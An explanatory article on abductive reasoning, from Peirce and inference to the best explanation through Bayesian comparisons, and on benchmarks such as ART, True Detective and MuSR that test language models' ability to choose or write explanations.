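# Abductive Reasoning as a Test for Language and Vision Models

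## What is abductive reasoning, and how does it differ from deduction and induction?

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, someone who sees wet pavement in the morning might conclude that it rained overnight. The conclusion is plausible but could be wrong, because a street-cleaning truck also leaves the pavement wet. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to a disease, detectives from fingerprints to a culprit, and physicists from the bending of a ray to invisible particles. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction and classed it as a third form of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction.

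Since 2019, artificial intelligence researchers have built tests of whether language models can reason abductively. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text and respond to it. Related models also take photographs and video as input. Whether a high score shows that a model reasoned abductively depends partly on the definition of abduction, and philosophers have used the word in two different senses.

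### Three inferences from one bag of beans

In his 1878 magazine article *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, Peirce explained the difference with a bag of white beans. He still called abduction "hypothesis" then. He used three statements: a rule about the bag, a case that falls under the rule, and a result. Each kind of inference takes two of these as premises and concludes the third.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
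|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Case: this handful came from the bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from the bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came from the bag. |

To illustrate abduction, Peirce imagines walking into a room that holds several bags of different beans, with a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that contains only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. The guess is reasonable, but someone could also have brought the beans in from the kitchen.

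Peirce's other examples are closer to everyday use. At a seaport in a Turkish province, he met a man on horseback, surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honor, so he inferred that the man was the governor. He also inferred from fossil fish found far inland that the sea had once covered the land. In both examples, the conclusion is a different kind of fact from the evidence. Induction uses a sample of beans to draw a conclusion about more beans, while abduction uses beans or fossils to infer something that happened. Peirce thought abduction was much weaker than induction and often supported only a guess.

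The bean version requires a ready-made rule, and a puzzled person often has none. Peirce's *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903), part of a lecture series, has a looser form that became the standard one:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

### Why a fallacy can be a good inference

Without the surprise and the suspicion, this argument has the form "if A, then C; C; therefore A", a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. *Types of Inferences*, a chapter in an OpenStax textbook, illustrates it with school closures. Suppose that schools always close when more than three inches of snow falls. One can deduce a closure from that much snow, but not the snow from a closure, since a broken boiler also closes schools.

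Peirce defended the argument on the grounds that its conclusion is weaker than that of a deduction. He wrote that an argument is "none the less logical for being weak", as long as its strength is not overstated. The conclusion of his schema is only that there is reason to suspect A, whereas the fallacy is to conclude that A is true.

That answers the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't help distinguish a good suspicion from a silly one, because both have the same form. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, revised June 2025) describes coming down to find a plate, breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table. A housemate probably had a midnight snack. But a burglar who stopped to eat would also have left crumbs, and so would a housemate who arranged the table to fool the others. All three hypotheses would explain the crumbs,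 but the burglar and the prank are more contrived.

A good abduction needs a hypothesis that was not far-fetched to begin with and evidence that would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false. Peirce illustrated the second requirement in 1878. An anonymous letter is written on a torn piece of paper. In a suspect's desk, which only the suspect can open, investigators find another piece whose torn edge fits the letter's in every irregularity. The inference that the letter came from the suspect is strong because two torn edges hardly ever match by accident.

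### Certainty, revision and new information

A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. Induction and abduction give no such guarantee. For example, if 96 percent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is one of those students, we can infer by induction that she very probably speaks both, but she may belong to the other 4 percent.

A valid deduction stays valid when new premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and induction and abduction both lack it. Douven gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out badly and have now been seen jogging together. The natural explanation is that they made up. Then we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. The earlier facts are all still true, but the conclusion no longer follows. This matters for testing because a reasoner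 who does abduction properly should change the explanation when a new fact undermines it.

A deduction also adds nothing that was not at least implicit in the premises. The conclusions of induction and abduction go beyond the premises, so they cannot be certain. Philosophers call such inferences ampliative.

Induction and abduction both differ from deduction in all three respects. Douven says that they differ from each other because abduction appeals to explanation, whereas induction relies only on observed frequencies. He admits that the boundary is awkward. Either kind of reasoning can lead from the same premises to the same conclusion. For example, a person who has seen many gray elephants and none of any other color may conclude that all elephants are gray by extrapolating from the sightings, or because that would best explain them.

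The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. According to the book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, his main thesis was that extrapolating from observed cases to all cases has no warrant of its own and is a good inference only when the general rule best explains the observed cases. Other philosophers have tried the opposite reduction, treating explanatory inference as a form of induction. Peirce conceded in 1910 that he had more or less mixed up the two in almost everything he published before 1900.

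Abduction is still worth distinguishing from induction. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that an astronomer can extrapolate from the reddened light of one star to the reddened light of the next, but never from reddened light to the conclusion that the star is moving away, because nobody has observed the motion. Most of the interesting inferences in science and in detective stories are of this second kind. Sherlock Holmes calls them deductions, which Lipton notes is wrong. The distinction also matters for language models. A model that answers "rain" only because "wet pavement" and "rain" often occur together in its training text has reached the right answer by something nearer to induction.

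### Forming a hypothesis and choosing one

Peirce saw abduction as the source of hypotheses. Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement to his main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him calling it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". On this view, inquiry starts with abduction, which supplies a hypothesis. Deduction then works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were true, and induction checks those predictions to evaluate the hypothesis.

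Peirce's own schema does not explain how people come up with hypotheses. Harry Frankfurt observed in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise ("if A were true..."), so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Frankfurt considered a more modest reading, on which abduction only selects which hypotheses deserve a test. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact, so abduction would rule out almost none of them. Douven thinks this second objection is too quick. A hypothesis can logically imply a fact without explaining it, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses explain it well. The first objection seems to stand, since the schema only describes what to do with a hypothesis someone already has.

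Harman's inference to the best explanation starts at that point. In the passage that Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces, a reasoner has several hypotheses that might explain the evidence and must be able to reject the rivals before accepting one. The reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other. Harman described a better explanation only briefly, as one that is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc, and able to explain more. Philosophers now usually use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation.

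Lipton pointed out that the "best" explanation could mean the one most likely to be correct, or the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. He called these the likeliest and the loveliest explanations. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. If "best" just meant likeliest, the theory would explain little about how people judge which explanation is likeliest. Lipton therefore claimed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and judge a hypothesis probable because it would explain a lot, precisely and by a definite mechanism.

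How good a guide it is remains an open question. Douven cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overestimated the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. This matters for tests built by asking people which explanation is better, because their answers may reflect a preference for lovely explanations as much as a judgment about which ones are likely.

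The discovery of Neptune involved both activities. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. One explanation was that Newton's theory was wrong. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each thought of another, an undiscovered eighth planet, and judged it the better explanation. Thinking of the planet was abduction in Peirce's sense, and preferring it to the failure of Newton's theory was inference to the best explanation.

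Selecting a hypothesis and generating one require different tests. In a selection test, the model chooses or ranks candidate explanations. ART, for example, uses short stories and asks the model to pick the more plausible of two explanations. In a generation test, the model receives only the observation and must write the explanation itself. Selection is easy to score because there is an answer key, but generation is hard to score because a great many hypotheses could explain the same fact, which was Frankfurt's concern, and a sensible one may be nothing like the one the test's makers had in mind.

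*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* argues that scientists often use abduction to support a hypothesis without having weighed any rivals, and that philosophers who assume otherwise confuse what would justify an inference with what the reasoner actually thought. For example, a beachcomber who sees footprints concludes that somebody walked there. A beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have first ruled out that the prints came from the decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. Which rivals a person or a machine considered is an empirical question, and a correct conclusion does not settle it.

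### The best of a bad lot

In the simplest version of inference to the best explanation, a person starts with evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, and infers that the candidate that best explains E is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to this rule in 1989, which is that it compares only the candidates on the list. If the true explanation is not among them, the rule still selects one of them, which is merely "the best of a bad lot". To trust the rule, people would have to believe that they are especially good at including the right explanation among the few they think of, and van Fraassen saw no reason to believe that.

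After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the oddity, but nobody in Le Verrier's day could have included it among the candidate explanations.

Adding "none of the above" to the list makes it cover every possibility but does not solve the problem. Douven explains that this entry will rank last as an explanation even when it is true, because it makes no definite predictions.

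He finds more promise in a reply that starts from a mismatch in the rule. The premise is comparative (this hypothesis explains the evidence better than those), but the conclusion is absolute (this hypothesis is true). The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed making both comparative: if a hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals do, infer that it is closer to the truth than they are. That inference requires no special gift for thinking of the true hypothesis. Alan Musgrave and Lipton instead strengthened the premise, so that the best explanation must also be satisfactory in its own right. Their version is nearer to what a doctor needs, because a doctor has to treat the patient for a particular condition, and knowing only that one diagnosis is closer to the truth than two others does not establish that the patient has it. But their version still lacks a criterion for when an explanation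 is good enough.

The objection matters for test design. In a selection test, the makers write the list of explanations and include an acceptable one, so the model never faces a bad lot. It could score perfectly and still be unable to think of the right explanation on its own, so testing that ability requires a generation test.

### Priors and likelihoods

Probability theory gives a way to put numbers on these comparisons. Bayes' rule states how probable a hypothesis H is once the evidence E is in:

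P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the observation. It is usually the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of. But P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them. We only need to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divide one product by the other.

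In the wet pavement example, the prior probability of rain on any given night might be 0.30, and that of street cleaning 0.05. The probability that the pavement is wet in the morning would be 0.95 after rain and 0.99 after cleaning. We then learn that only one side of the street is wet. Rain almost never wets only one side, so the probability of this pattern is 0.01 if the water came from rain. A cleaning truck often works along a single curb, so the probability is 0.5 if the water came from cleaning.

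| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of wet pavement | Product | Probability that only one side is wet | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.01 | 0.00285 |
| Street cleaning | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0495 | 0.5 | 0.02475 |

After the first observation, rain leads by 0.285 to 0.0495, or about 5.8 to 1, even though cleaning has the higher likelihood. A reasoner who considered only how strongly each hypothesis predicts wet pavement would choose cleaning, ignoring how rarely the truck comes. After the second observation, cleaning leads by 0.02475 to 0.00285, or about 8.7 to 1. The new fact is fifty times as probable under cleaning as under rain, which is more than enough to overturn the earlier lead, just as new information changed the conclusion in the Tim and Harry example.

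The second observation is powerful because it provides a contrast. Many things could explain why a street is wet, but few could explain why only one side is. Information Philosopher gives a similar example, in which wet grass beside a dry street suggests a sprinkler. Lipton finds the same pattern in the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who investigated childbed fever in a hospital with two maternity wards. Overcrowding, poor diet or something in the district's air might have explained why women fell ill, but not why nearly all the cases were in one ward. Medical students who came straight from autopsies examined women only in that ward, and the fever there declined when Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands.

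Odds of 5.8 to 1 for rain over cleaning would make rain 85 percent probable only if there were no other possible explanations, but a burst water main is a third. Van Fraassen's worry therefore still applies when hypotheses are compared numerically, because the ratio between two hypotheses gives no information about one that was left out.

Bayes' rule has no term for explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes inference to the best explanation redundant. Lipton held that the two work together. People seldom have numbers for priors and likelihoods, he argued, so they estimate them by asking how well each hypothesis would explain the evidence. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule giving the best explanation more credit than Bayes' rule allows will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Douven replied that such a rule may make up for this by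 settling on the truth faster. He also reported experiments in which people favored the better explanation more than Bayes' rule permits, and in which those who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

None of this is settled, but researchers test AI models anyway. A story or photograph comes without probabilities, so test makers normally rely on human judgment about which explanation is most plausible. Priors and likelihoods still help explain wrong answers. A model may choose a cause that fits the evidence but is too rare to be the best explanation, or a common cause that fits the evidence poorly.

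### Benchmarks, chance levels and vision-language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models with each other or with people. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the average score from random guessing. The chance level is 50 percent with two options per question and 25 percent with four. A score of 60 percent is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on a two-option test, but nearly half of the way on a four-option test. Luck matters more on small tests. Random guessing usually scores within about three points of 50 percent on 1,000 two-option questions, but within about ten points on 100. Generation tests have no comparable chance level, since random words almost never form an explanation.

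A vision-language model takes images or video together with text. In a common design, one neural network turns the picture into a series of numerical codes, and a language model processes these with the question and writes a reply. Other models only compute how well a sentence fits a picture, which is enough to rank explanations. With both kinds, the observation to be explained can be visual, as in Sherlock, a dataset of photographs paired with inferences people drew from details in them.

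## How are language models tested on choosing the better explanation?

The best-known selection test is ART, which Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. Earlier programs for abduction mostly used formal logic. Bhagavatula and colleagues considered this too rigid for everyday language, so they built ART from very short stories in plain English. They called its selection task abductive natural language inference, or αNLI.

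Each question gives two observations, one from the start of a story and one from its end, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The model has to choose the more plausible hypothesis, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) reprint one question in *AbductionBench*, a comparison of recent models on 27 datasets. The narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and later the couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The two hypotheses are that they went cycling at a lake that day and that they had no time to do anything. Cycling is the better explanation, because it fits a free day and would make people want to rest in the evening. The model only has to fill a gap in an ordinary day, since nothing in this story is surprising in Peirce's sense.

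### Writing the right and wrong answers

The observations in ART are the beginnings and endings of stories from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, wrote what might have happened in between. They were told to use fewer than ten words and a style simple enough for a child. Five workers wrote a hypothesis for each story.

Other workers turned these plausible hypotheses into implausible ones by changing up to five words (the paper's appendix gives the limit as four). The new hypotheses had to stay on topic, so one for a story about doctors could mention a diagnosis but not aliens. Because each implausible hypothesis is an edited copy of a plausible one, the two usually have a similar length, vocabulary and style. The dataset has about 20,000 stories and more than 200,000 hypotheses. On average, each training story has four plausible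 and nine implausible hypotheses.

Small edits can still leave a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model find the answer without making the intended inference. For example, if workers often spoiled a sentence by inserting "not", a model could do well by avoiding sentences that contain "not". BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, chose correctly more than 88 percent of the time after Bhagavatula and colleagues trained it on their stories. Some of that success could have come from shortcuts, so the researchers looked for harder pairs with a procedure called adversarial filtering.

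### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering selects questions that a particular model finds hard. ART's version searches each story's pool of hypotheses for a plausible and an implausible one that BERT struggles to tell apart:

1. Start with one plausible and one implausible hypothesis for each story, and split the stories at random into two groups.
2. Train BERT on the first group.
3. Run BERT on the second group. For each pair, subtract its score for the implausible hypothesis from its score for the plausible one. If the difference is positive, BERT has answered correctly.
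4. Keep every pair that BERT got wrong. If BERT got a pair right, then with probability *t* replace it with another pair from the same story that has a smaller difference.
5. Put the two groups back together and repeat, for 50 rounds in all.

Suppose BERT gives the plausible hypothesis 0.9 and the implausible one 0.2, a difference of 0.7. If another pair from the same story scores 0.6 and 0.5, a difference of 0.1, adversarial filtering can switch to that pair. It replaces an easy pair with probability *t*, which stays above 0.98 for the first 25 rounds and then falls toward 0.2. Nearly every easy pair is replaced at first, and fewer are replaced later, which helps the procedure settle. People wrote both hypotheses in ART, whereas an earlier version of adversarial filtering used machine-written wrong answers that a model could recognize by their style.

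Filtering cut BERT's score from more than 88 percent to 68.9 percent, and that of OpenAI's first GPT model from 80 to 63.1 percent. Crowdworkers scored 91.4 percent. A simple classifier that used only features such as length, word overlap and sentiment scored about 50 percent, so the most obvious shortcuts were gone, but BERT still scored 59.5 percent when given only the hypotheses.

Each model did worst on the questions it had helped to select. When Bhagavatula and colleagues filtered with GPT instead of BERT, GPT scored below 53 percent but BERT scored 72 percent. The original comparison with people is therefore unfair to BERT, because the filtering removed pairs that BERT got right, regardless of how people did on them. This explains part of BERT's deficit of more than 22 points. The comparison is fairer for later models, which were not used in the filtering.

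### Why both observations matter

In another story, Carl goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and he leaves very frustrated. One hypothesis is that the cashier was rude, and the other is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second is correct, but a model that checks the two observations separately could easily choose the first.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h given both observations is proportional to

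P(h | O₁) × P(O₂ | h, O₁)

Here the prior is for someone who has gone to buy flour tortillas, and the likelihood of Carl's frustration depends on both the event and his errand. A model that treats the observations separately uses P(O₂ | h) as the likelihood, which leaves out the errand. It is then estimating how frustrated any shopper would be. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood for any shopper | Product | Likelihood for a shopper who needs flour tortillas | Product |
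|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cashier was rude | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The store had only corn tortillas | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The rude cashier is favored 25 to 1 as the explanation when the observations are kept separate, but the missing tortillas are favored 1.8 to 1 when both are considered together. Few shoppers would care that a store had run out of flour tortillas, but Carl came specifically to buy them.

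Bhagavatula and colleagues built a version of BERT for each approach. On the finished test, the two versions scored about the same, with 68.9 percent for the separate version and 68.6 percent for the joint version. One reason is that they had filtered the questions with the joint version, which replaced many of the pairs that version got right. On the questions filtered with GPT, the joint version scored 72.0 percent and the separate version 65.3 percent.

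Another reason is that most ART questions are unlike Carl's. Crowdworkers examined the wrong answers in 1,000 test questions. In 32.5 percent of them, the wrong answer was unlikely to follow the first observation, and in 45.3 percent it was unlikely to lead to the second. In the other 22.2 percent, the wrong answer made a coherent story that was less plausible than the right one. On those questions, the joint version scored 62.5 percent and the separate version 58.5 percent. A model can therefore answer many ART questions by ruling out a hypothesis that doesn't fit one of the observations, without weighing two coherent explanations.

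### From everyday causes to murder mysteries

*e-CARE*, by Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), has more than 21,000 questions, each with only one observation. The model sees an event and chooses the more plausible of two causes or two effects. In one question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire. The right effect is that his fingers feel burnt immediately, and the wrong one is that the block stays the same. Annotators wrote each question from a general fact, in this case that copper conducts heat well. Du and colleagues then used a filtering procedure modeled on ART's to replace easy wrong answers. People answered 92 percent of 200 sampled questions correctly. The best model they tested, a version of BERT, scored 75.4 percent on the full test.

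Predicting that Tom will burn his fingers is not abduction, because it goes from a cause to an effect instead of explaining an observation. A score on all of e-CARE mixes abduction with prediction, so *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction that also tested models, used only the questions about causes.

Detective stories are harder because the clues are scattered and innocent people also look guilty. Del and Fishel (2022) built *True Detective* from 191 puzzles on the website 5 Minute Mystery. Each story is about 1,200 words long, and the reader usually has to pick the culprit from four or five suspects. Random guessing would solve about 24 percent of the puzzles.

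*AbductionBench* gives the full text of one puzzle, about a man named Louis who was stabbed in the fitting room of a department store. A salesman last saw him alive at 10:36 and found his body at 11:10. The first suspect had left the fitting room by 10:25. The second went home without trying anything on. The third was at the cash register placing an order from 10:50 until after 11:00. The fourth, Justin Tanner, took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it. The reader has to put the timeline together and eliminate the other suspects, because no single sentence shows that Tanner did it.

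Visitors to the website solved 47 percent of the puzzles on their first try, based on nearly 2,000 attempts per puzzle. The ten best solvers got 80 to 90 percent. Some of the puzzles may be badly made. Del and Fishel acknowledge that on the hardest ones, readers may prefer a different explanation from the one the puzzle's author intended. GPT-4 chose the wrong answer 17 percent of the time even when they gave it the author's written solution.

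Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *MuSR* by fixing the answer before writing the story. For each murder mystery, a program creates two suspects and makes one the murderer. The murderer gets a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets only two of these, plus a suspicious fact unrelated to the crime, such as belonging to a gang. GPT-4 then breaks each fact into smaller facts that imply it, and writes a story of about 1,000 words around the smaller ones. A filter rejects giveaways such as the word "motive".

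In one of these stories, someone kills a dancer with a blowgun dart. Both suspects, Clara and Homer, have a motive and access to a blowgun. But the story places only Clara near the dance studio around the time of the murder, so she is the correct answer. People score 92.1 percent on these mysteries, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sprague and colleagues describe this as deductive reasoning, although later studies count it as a test of abduction. Both are partly right. The reader has to infer from a few hints that Clara had a motive, and that inference is plausible but could be wrong. Once the reader knows which suspect had the means, motive and opportunity, the murderer's identity follows from a rule.

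### Causes of real events

SemEval is an annual competition for systems that process language. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) organized *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, in which systems have to find the direct causes of real events. For each question, the system gets an event, four possible causes and about 20 news articles, some of which the organizers included only as distractions. The articles for a question total 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The system must select every direct cause on the list, and about 44 percent of the questions released for training and development have more than one correct answer.

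In one question, the model has to explain why videos of an assassination spread on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister. The wrong answers are that the gun was handmade, that security arrested a suspect, and that Abe had held a government post in the early 2000s, all of which are true. In ART, the model has to judge which of two events probably happened, whereas here it often has to judge which of several real events led directly to another. Cao and colleagues give the example of a flood, for which they would accept heavy rain as a direct cause but not global warming. That is a decision about what counts as a good explanation, and a system that understood the flood could still lose points for disagreeing with it.

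Some questions include the option "None of the others are correct causes", so a system that always picks the best of the listed causes will sometimes be wrong. This makes the test the only one of these that deals with van Fraassen's "bad lot", the possibility that all the available explanations are false.

A system earns one point for exactly the right set of causes, half a point for an incomplete set with no wrong answers, and nothing otherwise. Choosing one option at random would earn about 0.27 points per question. Because a single wrong choice earns no points for the question, the scoring favors caution, and many teams adjusted their systems accordingly.

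Cao and colleagues did not report a human score, but they did report how well their three annotators agreed on whether one event had directly caused another. Agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answer key is therefore a majority opinion on questions that people often disagree about.

The winning team still scored 0.95, and the other 18 teams scored between 0.30 and 0.91. In an earlier trial on 200 questions, GPT-4 had scored about 0.69 without special preparation. The winners combined a search through the articles, a language model, and rules that corrected inconsistent answers and handled options that came up repeatedly. They built this system for the competition, so its score is weak evidence of how well a language model would do by itself.

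### Scores in 2026

*Wiring the 'Why'* gives results for 11 models on four of these tests. The two strongest overall were OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4:

| Test | Guessing | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 50% | 91.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| e-CARE, causes only | 50% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| True Detective | 24% | 47.0% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 50% | 92.1% | 68.0% | 60.8% |

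On the two short tests, the models score within about five points of people. The long mysteries are much harder for them. On MuSR, GPT-5.4 gets only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and scores lower than the older GPT-4o.

*AbductionBench*, from later in 2026, reports much better results. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 percent on ART and 73.3 percent on True Detective. Its True Detective score is 30 points above GPT-5.4's and well above the average website visitor's.

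Gemini-3.8-Flash's 30-point lead could reflect the model or the test conditions, which were quite different, and the two studies have no model in common that would separate these effects. *Wiring the 'Why'* required models to reply with only the number of an option. *AbductionBench* tested each model both with a direct answer and with written reasoning first. On ART, reasoning raised the score of another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, from 88.0 to 93.3 percent. The gain can be larger on a long mystery. GPT-4 solved 27 percent of the True Detective puzzles when Del and Fishel asked for an immediate answer, and 38 percent when they let it reason step by step. GPT-5.4's 42.9 percent is best compared with the 27 percent, since both scores come from immediate answers to the same puzzles.

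The instructions also differed in wording. One of the prompts that *AbductionBench* used for True Detective warns the model that the obvious reading is usually wrong. This is a useful hint about how people write mysteries, and neither the website's visitors nor GPT-5.4 is known to have received it.

The number of questions also matters. *Wiring the 'Why'* used 500 questions from ART and all 191 mysteries from True Detective, while *AbductionBench* used 50 from each and averaged three attempts. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points for a score of 94 percent and 12 points for 73 percent. The gap between the studies on ART could be partly luck, but the gap on True Detective is too large for luck to explain.

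The answers may have been in some models' training text, because ART and the mysteries have been online for years. Sprague and colleagues gave this as one reason to generate stories by program, since a program can always produce new ones.

Neither study includes the strongest models available in late 2026, which would probably score higher. *AbductionBench* also tested Jev, a commercial system that chooses among options without producing any text. Jev scored 86.7 percent on ART but only 36.0 percent on True Detective. This suggests that choosing between ART's two short sentences doesn't require written reasoning, while combining evidence from a long story may.

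### What the human score on ART means

Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 percent on ART, higher than the human score of 91.4 percent. But on 50 questions, that difference is little more than one question, and the human score is not what one person would typically get.

Bhagavatula and colleagues showed each question to three crowdworkers and counted the majority's choice as the human answer. A majority vote hides individual mistakes, because one worker can be wrong as long as the other two are right. If each worker is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

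3p² − 2p³

For this to equal 0.914, p has to be about 0.82, so three people who each get 82 percent right could produce the reported score by voting. But people tend to make mistakes on the same confusing questions, which makes voting less helpful, so the average worker probably did better than 82 percent. The paper's appendix describes a vote of seven workers instead of three, in which case p could be as low as 0.73.

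GPT-5.4's 87.2 percent is therefore below the human score but may be as good as a typical worker's. A model that reaches 91.4 percent matches a small panel of people who had no special training and no strong reason to concentrate.

A model that scores 91.4 percent matches the human panel only in how often it agrees with the answer key, which also came from crowdworkers. One worker wrote the "right" answer, and another tried to make it implausible to create the "wrong" one. When the panel disagrees with the key, the panel may be mistaken, or the altered sentence may be just as plausible as the original. Adversarial filtering could have made such cases more common, since a pair with no clearly better answer is hard for BERT too. A model that scores well above 91.4 percent must agree with the key on some questions where the panel did not. The model may have better judgment, or it may have learned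 patterns in how crowdworkers write sentences and make them implausible.

The human score on True Detective, 47 percent, is the average for individual visitors to the website. On most of the puzzles, between 40 and 60 percent of visitors pick the right suspect. Each puzzle has four or five suspects, so the right one would usually be the most popular choice. If the visitors had voted as the ART workers did, the human score would have been far higher than 47 percent, and perhaps higher than Gemini-3.8-Flash's 73.3 percent.

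## How can an explanation that a model writes itself be scored?

A test in which a model writes its own explanation has to give credit for good explanations that the test's makers never thought of. Bhagavatula and colleagues introduce abduction with a story in which Jenny cleans her house, goes to work leaving a window open a crack, and returns to find the house a mess. Their preferred explanation is that a thief broke in, but a raccoon could have climbed through the window, or the wind could have scattered her papers.

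A scoring method also has to reject empty explanations. "Something happened while Jenny was out" is almost certainly true, so it is hard to mark wrong, but it doesn't explain the mess. By Bayes' rule, if a hypothesis H was certain before the observation E, then P(E | H) = P(E), so the observation is exactly as surprising with the hypothesis as without it.

### Counting shared words

ART has a generation task called αNLG, in which a model is given the first and last observations of a story and writes what happened in between. Bhagavatula and colleagues scored the answers partly by comparing them with hypotheses that people had written. One measure they used was BLEU, which was developed for machine translation. A BLEU score ranges from 0 to 100 and is based on how many runs of one to four words in the answer also occur in a reference text.

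Suppose the reference is "A burglar broke into the house". The answer "A thief climbed through the window" is just as good, but it shares only the words "a" and "the" with the reference. "No burglar broke into the house" means the opposite and shares five words out of six.

In the 2019 results, BLEU reflected little of the difference in quality between human and model explanations. Crowdworkers accepted 96.0 percent of human-written hypotheses as explaining the observations, but only 44.6 percent of those from the best model, a version of GPT-2 with added commonsense knowledge. Yet the human-written hypotheses had a BLEU score of only 8.25 out of 100, about five points above the model's 3.03. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, so "thief" gets some credit for matching "burglar". It also put the two close together, at 53.3 for people and 48.5 for the model.

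The crowdworkers' verdicts were much more informative because raters could accept an explanation that nobody had anticipated. But every new model needs a new round of paid ratings. A yes-or-no question also can't separate an excellent explanation from an adequate one, and because raters already accepted 96 percent of the explanations people wrote, it leaves almost no room to show that a model writes better ones.

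### Asking which explanation is better

Raters can instead compare two explanations of the same observation. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) used this method for a dataset of unlikely outcomes. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. One explanation for this outcome is that Cameron's partner was excited about sharing the meal and Cameron didn't want to disappoint him.

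UNcommonsense has about 21,000 situations. Roughly half of the outcomes are wrong answers from older multiple-choice tests, and language models wrote the rest. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the likelihood of the outcomes from 1 to 5. It gave a 1 or 2 to 70.6 percent of the outcomes in the part based on short stories, compared with 20.8 percent in αNLG. UNcommonsense is therefore closer than αNLG to Peirce's idea that abduction starts from a surprising fact.

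Zhao and colleagues asked for explanations that follow naturally from the situation, make the outcome more likely, and leave little information missing. The first requirement concerns the prior and the second the likelihood. An explanation can easily meet one requirement at the expense of another. In one story, the power fails as a band begins to play, yet people end up dancing in a well-lit room. GPT-4 wrote that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight, which is detailed but improbable. A crowdworker wrote "Suddenly, they found the light switch", which is more likely but leaves a large gap in the story. GPT-4 expanded the crowdworker's idea into a plausible and complete explanation, in which the band's manager found the circuit breaker and restored the power.

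Raters chose the better of two explanations or called them equally good or equally bad. On situations about social behavior, they preferred crowdworkers' explanations in 30.8 percent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 32.4 percent. After GPT-4 had expanded the crowdworkers' explanations, raters preferred the expanded versions in 43.2 percent of comparisons and GPT-4's own explanations in 20.0 percent.

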